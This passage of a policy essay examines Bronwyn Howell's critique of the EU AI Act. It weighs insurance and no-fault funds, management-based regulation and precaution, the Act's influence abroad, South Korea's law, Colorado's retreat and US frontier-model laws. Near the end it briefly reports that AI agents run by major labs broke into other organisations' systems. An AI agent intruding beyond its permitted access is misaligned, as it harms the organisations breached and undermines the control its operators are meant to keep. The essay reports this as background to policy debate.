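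Some specialist insurers do sell cover for AI. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself, and underwriters at Beazley ask how a customer governs its AI before they offer cover. These policies cover at most about $25 million to $50 million per customer. They also bring back much of what Howell wanted to avoid, because customers must submit to an inspection or show that they manage their risks. So far, private insurance has mostly given customers another reason to manage risk rather than an alternative to doing so, and it works best for narrow tools whose failures an insurer can test.

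Researchers disagree about whether insurers will make AI safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will set prices that reward safer conduct. In a reply, the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers could do a lot to reduce harm, but concedes that this depends on many other conditions being met. Some firms may also be unable to afford cover. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament aide who supported the abandoned liability directive, warns in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* that leaving safety to insurers could hurt small European firms, most of which use AI built by others. Howell had raised the same worry about the cost of the Act.

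Her proposed fund could avoid some of these problems. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes no-fault schemes, which compensate victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Such a fund doesn't have to price every risk in advance. It could collect a general levy, and its administrators could decide whether a new kind of harm qualifies when somebody brings a claim. It therefore suits unknown harms better than Article 9 or a private insurance policy. However, a flat levy charges careful and careless developers the same, which weakens the incentive to be careful. A very large loss could also exhaust the fund. For catastrophic losses, CSIS recommends a government backstop modeled on the 1957 Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power.

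### Duties to keep looking for harm

Not everyone accepts that risk management needs a full list of harms at the start. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, agree with Howell that AI is too varied and changes too fast for regulators to prescribe fixed designs. They recommend management-based regulation, in which the law requires each company to search for risks, make its own plan to address them, monitor the results and revise the plan. They argue that this is most useful when harms are hidden or hard to specify, because it forces the company to keep looking. They count the Act's high-risk duties as an example, since Article 9 calls for a "continuous iterative process" throughout a system's life.

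This is a good answer to the claim that unknown harms make such duties pointless. A company can collect complaints from users without knowing what they will complain about. But the evidence that the approach works comes from other fields, where people already had a good idea of the hazards. Coglianese and Crum cite lower toxic emissions in American states that required pollution-prevention plans, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food producers had to plan for safety.

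Their AI example has the same limit, because hitting a pedestrian is one of the most foreseeable harms a car can cause. In 2018 a self-driving test car in Arizona killed a woman crossing the road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her correctly. Coglianese and Crum may be right that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. They also admit that companies may produce the required plans as a formality, and want auditors to check them. Howell had asked in April where the skilled people for such work would come from.

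Ebers starts from nearly the same premise as Howell. He writes that nobody can reliably assess the risks and benefits of a new AI system in advance, and accepts that risk-based rules handle unknown risks badly and usually need other rules alongside them. But he concludes that regulators should reassess systems throughout their lives and correct earlier classifications. He thinks the Commission can repair much of the Act through guidelines and amendments to the annex, using better evidence and weighing benefits properly. These changes would address Howell's complaint about arbitrary lists more fully than her complaint about unforeseeable harm.

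Neither reply covers what to do when the unknown harm might be a catastrophe. One option is to follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Sunstein takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows the probabilities. Most people would choose B, because they give up little to avoid something terrible. But maximin would also mean banning a new technology that could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, which Sunstein thinks would usually be a mistake. He also warns that a society could ruin itself by paying to remove every conceivable catastrophe.

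Sunstein therefore asks regulators how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Precaution makes most sense when the worst case is much worse and people would lose little by avoiding it. He adds that pure uncertainty is rare, since regulators can often give at least a rough range.

Howell's July post similarly argues that, when nobody knows the probability of a genuine catastrophe, regulators should block a release once "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. Sunstein's article concludes in very similar words that strong protective measures are then reasonable. Neither offers a formula for recognising that point. But blocking a release is the most expensive precaution, and the Act imposes only duties such as testing and incident reporting on the largest general-purpose models. By Sunstein's two questions, a regulator needs much less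 evidence of danger to justify those duties than to justify a ban.

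## 2025 and 2026: the EU model abroad and the American dispute over copying it

Howell accepts that common rules would save developers money. In June 2024 she wrote that a company selling an AI application in many countries faces different tastes and laws in each. If governments standardised their privacy laws, for instance, the company could prove its product in far fewer legal settings. She still prefers variety, because nobody knows how a new technology will turn out. She wants many kinds of application and many environments to test them in, and she thinks early regulation closes off some of these options.

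Howell's July 2024 post on competition extends the argument to the rules themselves, which she compares to rival products and to Darwin's species. When an industry is young, she argues, nobody knows the best way to govern it, so several arrangements should run side by side until people can see which works. If a government imposes its own choice early, a poor set of rules can survive simply because the law backs it. She gives the example of broadband, where she writes that strict European rules on open access and net neutrality led to less and later investment in new fixed lines than in the US.

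That comparison judges the rules by investment, and judging them by price might give a different result. Competition between rules therefore needs some agreement on what counts as success. It also works only if the people who choose the rules suffer when the rules fail. If one voluntary guideline tells the vendor of a CV-ranking tool to run expensive discrimination tests and another doesn't, the vendor saves money by choosing the second, and the rejected applicants have no say. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri studies a related problem, how countries and companies use regulation to protect their own interests.

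The options also differed less than Howell suggests. By her own account on AEI's blog, the EU Act and the NIST framework both follow ISO 31000, so a company that chose the NIST framework would go through much the same steps voluntarily. A better experiment would include a substantially different approach, such as the compensation funds she proposed later that year.

In November 2026 she returned to European law as a model for other countries, this time discussing the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest online platforms can use their market power. She and Mark Jamison were the named speakers at AEI's *The EU Digital Markets Act* (2026), an online event on 18 November about whether the DMA is a template or a threat. Five days earlier, AEI published Howell's post on rules that promote contestability and fairness, the two aims in the DMA's official title. The DMA mostly forbids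 conduct that regulators had already seen, such as a platform favouring its own services. Howell's argument about harms that nobody can list therefore doesn't apply to the DMA, and reasons not to copy the DMA aren't necessarily reasons not to copy the AI Act.

### How far the Act has spread

Howell feared in 2024 that the Act would become the global standard "by market or de jure actions". Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies change what they offer outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules. People often confuse both with the Act's own legal reach. As Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* explains, some EU laws apply directly to companies abroad whose actions have effects within the Union. An American firm that obeys the Act for its European customers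 is only following the law that applies to it.

Whether a company goes further depends on the cost of running two versions. Suppose the vendor of the CV tool would pay €200,000 a year to give its American customers the European version, with the extra logging and support. If a separate American version costs €300,000 a year to maintain, the vendor will sell the European one everywhere. If it costs €50,000, the vendor will keep both. Some duties are more likely than others to have effects outside Europe. A vendor that cleans up its training data for Europe has probably improved the model for applicants in Ohio too, but an employer in Ohio can still choose not to tell applicants that it uses the tool.

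Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both effects were likely for parts of the Act. They thought the de facto effect most likely among large American technology companies with high-risk systems. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, from the same year, predicted a more limited effect, with worldwide changes to software built into international platforms but much less change to systems that companies tailor to local customers. Nobody can properly test either forecast for the uses in Annex III yet, because the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for those uses until December 2027.

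Howell's own examples count against a de facto effect. She cites Meta's announcement that it would not launch its AI assistant in Europe, and a similar response from Apple. Meta was objecting to data protection law and Apple to the DMA, so neither case is about the AI Act. Both companies also kept their products out of Europe for a time while offering them elsewhere, rather than adopting European rules worldwide. The examples support her worry that Europeans will get new products late, but they are poor evidence that everyone else will have to follow Europe's rules.

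Legislatures have copied the Act less than its supporters hoped. According to Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, EU policymakers meant the law to be a blueprint, and the Council spoke of a possible "global standard for AI regulation". CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few imitators and named Canada and Brazil as the major economies closest to the EU's approach. Canada's bill then died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Privacy Laws & Business also counts Chile as a substantial imitator.

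Howell's own region did not follow the EU. Australia decided against a separate AI law. The Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* calls this a "structural gamble" because old statutes may not cover risks that cut across several fields. New Zealand's government promised businesses a "light touch". In *New AI strategy is long on ‘economic opportunity’*, a comment published by Howell's university, Lensen (2025) counts the country among the most relaxed on AI regulation and criticises the strategy for neglecting ethical and social risks. The Lowy piece also warns that a country without its own rules may become locked into frameworks written elsewhere. If so, Howell's preference for waiting could help bring about the uniformity she fears, at least in small countries that import most of their AI.

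*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* finds that the Act's impact abroad fits "experimentalist governance" better than the Brussels effect. Under experimentalist governance, governments set broad goals, try different ways to reach them, compare the results and revise the rules. This is close to what Howell wants. The large difference is that she relies on firms to choose the better rules, while experimentalists rely on public bodies to compare results. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, still sees the US, China and Europe as three powers with different regulatory models. Rapid convergence on a single rulebook, which Howell called the worst possible outcome, has not happened.

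### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea is a more useful case than Canada because its law is in force. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU Act, it puts heavier duties on AI in sensitive uses. These "high-impact" systems include AI for hiring, loan decisions, medical care and energy supply. Their operators must have a risk management plan, assign a person to oversee the system and document what they have done. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. Large foreign providers need a representative in the country.

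The Korean law has no list of banned uses like Article 5, and it doesn't require high-impact systems to pass a European-style conformity assessment before sale. Its extra safety duties for very large models begin at 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, compared with €35 million or more under the EU Act. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year for fines. Much of the statute promotes the industry through support for data centres, training data and research.

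Korea adopted the idea of ranking uses by danger but left out most of the penalties. Howell's objection to risk management also applies to the Korean duties, because operators in Korea can't plan for unlisted harms any better than operators in the EU can. Her worry about cost applies much less. The two laws could provide the comparison she asks for if someone measured whether Korean applicants and patients suffer more harm than European ones, but the EU duties start so late that there is little to compare before 2028.

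### Colorado's law and the moratorium

The American law most like the EU Act was Colorado's AI law, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, the same day AEI published Pethokoukis's interview with Howell. In it, Pethokoukis imagined Americans congratulating themselves on a new "American AI Act" without having solved the problem. Howell agreed and said that managing risk is different from creating safety.

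The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*, an opinion piece against state rules, describes the Colorado law as modelled in spirit on the EU's risk-based approach. Both laws divide duties between the company that develops a high-risk system and the one that uses it. But the Colorado law, passed in 2024, was narrower, targeting discrimination in important decisions such as those on jobs, loans and housing, and it had no counterpart to the EU's bans. Companies had to take reasonable care, and following NIST's framework could form part of their defence, which gave legal weight to guidance Howell had praised for being voluntary.

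Her argument from unknown harms has little force against a law aimed only at discrimination. The complaint about cost is more serious, and Colorado's governor, Polis, shared it. In September 2025, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Congress that Polis had warned that the law he had signed would "create a complex compliance regime" for developers and users of AI (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). Thierer said Polis wanted Congress to override state AI laws, including Colorado's.

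MLex reported that Colorado's AI law, then the only state law aimed at consumer protection and high-risk systems, would apply from February 2026. In August 2025 the legislature moved the start to 30 June 2026. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) lists Colorado, Utah and Texas among the states where federal pressure then succeeded in rolling back or narrowing legislation. Federal pressure can't fully explain what happened in Colorado, because the first delay came months before the executive order that the commentary credits. Thierer attributes that delay to the law's costs and confusing provisions.

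Politicians in Washington argued as much about who should regulate AI as about how to regulate it. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). That May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The vote shows how unpopular the moratorium was, but it is little evidence of support for European-style rules, since a senator could defend a state's right to legislate and still dislike Colorado's AI law.

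President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, he threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. An executive order can put pressure on a state, but it can't repeal a state law. Overriding one requires an act of Congress or a court ruling that existing federal law already preempts it.

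Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state laws. The GW commentary reports more than 1,200 AI bills and almost 150 enacted laws in 2025. These totals exaggerate the similarity to Europe, because many of the laws are narrow. MLex found in 2024 that most state lawmakers were concentrating on deepfakes. Still, a company that sells nationwide has to comply with every binding state law, and the strictest may determine how it builds its product. The variety Howell praised in 2024 was different, because firms could choose among voluntary guidelines. Binding state laws compete in that way only if firms can choose where to do business.

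Her reasoning doesn't clearly support a single federal law either. She accepted that states and Congress could write one set of rules into law once the industry had matured and those rules had proved better. A federal statute passed before then would be the early, uniform choice she warned against, and a federal ban on state rules with nothing in their place would stop states from experimenting.

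### Why critics and defenders disagree about copying

Opponents of the EU model object to it for different reasons. The technology industry group CCIA publicised Ebers's study of the Act in 2024 with a warning that lawmakers elsewhere should not adopt the EU's approach "without careful consideration", because key provisions are not truly risk-based. A country could meet that objection by writing a better risk-based law. Howell's objection would apply to that law too, since its risk classes would still depend on knowledge that she thinks nobody has about generative AI. Thierer's testimony is mostly about the burden of conflicting state laws, which even a strict federal law could remove.

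On the other side, Center for American Progress' *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape* argues that thoughtful regulation speeds up the development and adoption of technology, so safety and progress need not conflict. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* goes further and calls the claim that regulation blocks innovation a political narrative. It says this narrative has reversed federal policy and is now discouraging regulators in Europe. Clear rules can help a cautious buyer trust a product. But companies' losses after the EU's privacy law suggest that there is sometimes a trade-off, and it seems to hurt small firms more.

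Gross reports in *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers* that the Act is a model for many American lawmakers who care about consumer protection and a cautionary tale for others who care more about innovation. Both groups can point to real features of the Act. They disagree partly about which mistakes are easier to reverse. Howell worries about products that never appear because of an early rule, which nobody can count, while defenders of regulation worry about harms that a company could have prevented, which have identifiable victims.

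### State laws for the largest models

While Colorado retreated, three larger states passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California's SB 53 requires their developers to be open about safety, and New York's RAISE Act adds incident reporting and an oversight office. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which requires independent third-party audits of AI labs' safety practices. The GW commentary says the three laws share their scope, definitions and main duties, and together move American regulation towards something comparable to the EU Act.

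According to the commentary, Congress shows the same tendency. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would turn the three states' approach into federal law and preempt other state law. Developers would report on safety measures and incidents to a federal centre, which would license their auditors. The GW commentary describes this as stricter than the EU Act because a European manufacturer can often declare its own product compliant.

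That comparison mixes two parts of the Act. Self-declaration applies to high-risk systems such as the CV tool, whereas the American draft covers frontier models. Its nearest European counterpart is the Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which also include evaluation and incident reporting. The draft would still require more independent checking than those duties do, but the gap is smaller than the commentary implies. The similarities also don't prove copying. The commentary places the draft in the tradition of American product-safety law, and two governments can adopt incident reporting separately because it is a common way to learn about dangerous products.

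This development is awkward for Howell's critique. The European model lost ground in America on known harms such as discrimination, where risk management works fairly well. Its provisions for general-purpose models have American parallels, even though her doubts about foreseeing harm are most persuasive there. However, audits and incident reports can pick up harms that nobody listed in advance.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in September 2026 that American guardrails were coming anyway. The three state laws support her claim at the state level. The federal discussion draft is still far from becoming law, and its rules would come with the preemption that many defenders of state law oppose.

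### The call for a slowdown

By September, the American debate had moved from hiring software to the pace of AI development. Hendrix (2026) writes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems over the preceding months. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Hendrix (2026) writes in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* that it seemed to many to be a moment of crisis, and that some of the most intense talk of doomsday came from inside the AI companies.

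The Trump administration rejected a slowdown. Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins", though he also said that the country could put guardrails in place. The public was more worried. In the five national polls that Hendrix compared, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters asked different questions, so the range can't show a trend, and people who think AI is moving too fast may not support a particular law.

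Howell's post of 25 September puts the responsibility on AI leaders. AEI's summary warns them against "kicking the regulatory can down the road". Wheeler takes the opposite position in the title of a Brookings article, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, and stresses the need to make AI labs decide in the public interest.

Labs find it harder to slow down voluntarily than to do ordinary product testing voluntarily. A lab that pauses alone loses customers and researchers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to wait for the others even if all would prefer to move more slowly. An agreement would remove some of that pressure, but the labs would need a way to check that everyone complied, and American competition law limits what rivals can agree to. A government could help with both problems without choosing the speed itself, for example by authorising an agreement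 and inspecting compliance.

In her interview with Pethokoukis, Howell suggested that product safety might be the wrong model for AI and mentioned the work of Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation water. Ostrom found that users often succeed in making their own rules without a regulator in charge, but in her successful cases they could usually watch one another and punish those who broke the rules. An AI company can't easily see what a rival is training, so self-government among labs would probably need inspectors or compulsory disclosure, which would make it more like the state laws.

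In November Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation for frontier developers, including mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. Howell's post of 4 December gives equal weight to the industries that use AI. According to AEI's summary, the "AI application genie" is already out of the bottle, and nobody can or should expect frontier developers to manage the risks alone. The summary does not mention Amodei or the EU Act.

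The autumn's break-ins show why a law might need to cover both frontier developers and sectors such as banking and health care. The company that runs an agent can restrict what it does and watch for misuse, while the organisation the agent breaks into can fix weaknesses that any intruder might exploit. Rules for frontier developers alone would not address those weaknesses. If only banks or hospitals were regulated, each target would have to defend itself against the same model. The EU Act already covers both the model and many of its uses, although the duties for most listed uses have not yet started.

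It is unclear whether any lawmaker, agency or hearing has cited Howell's work in these disputes. The health care trade publication HealthExec covered her October 2024 report, which shows some attention outside AEI but does not show that she influenced legislation. Similar arguments were already common in Washington, and the GW commentary and Thierer attribute Colorado's retreat to federal pressure, costs and unclear provisions.
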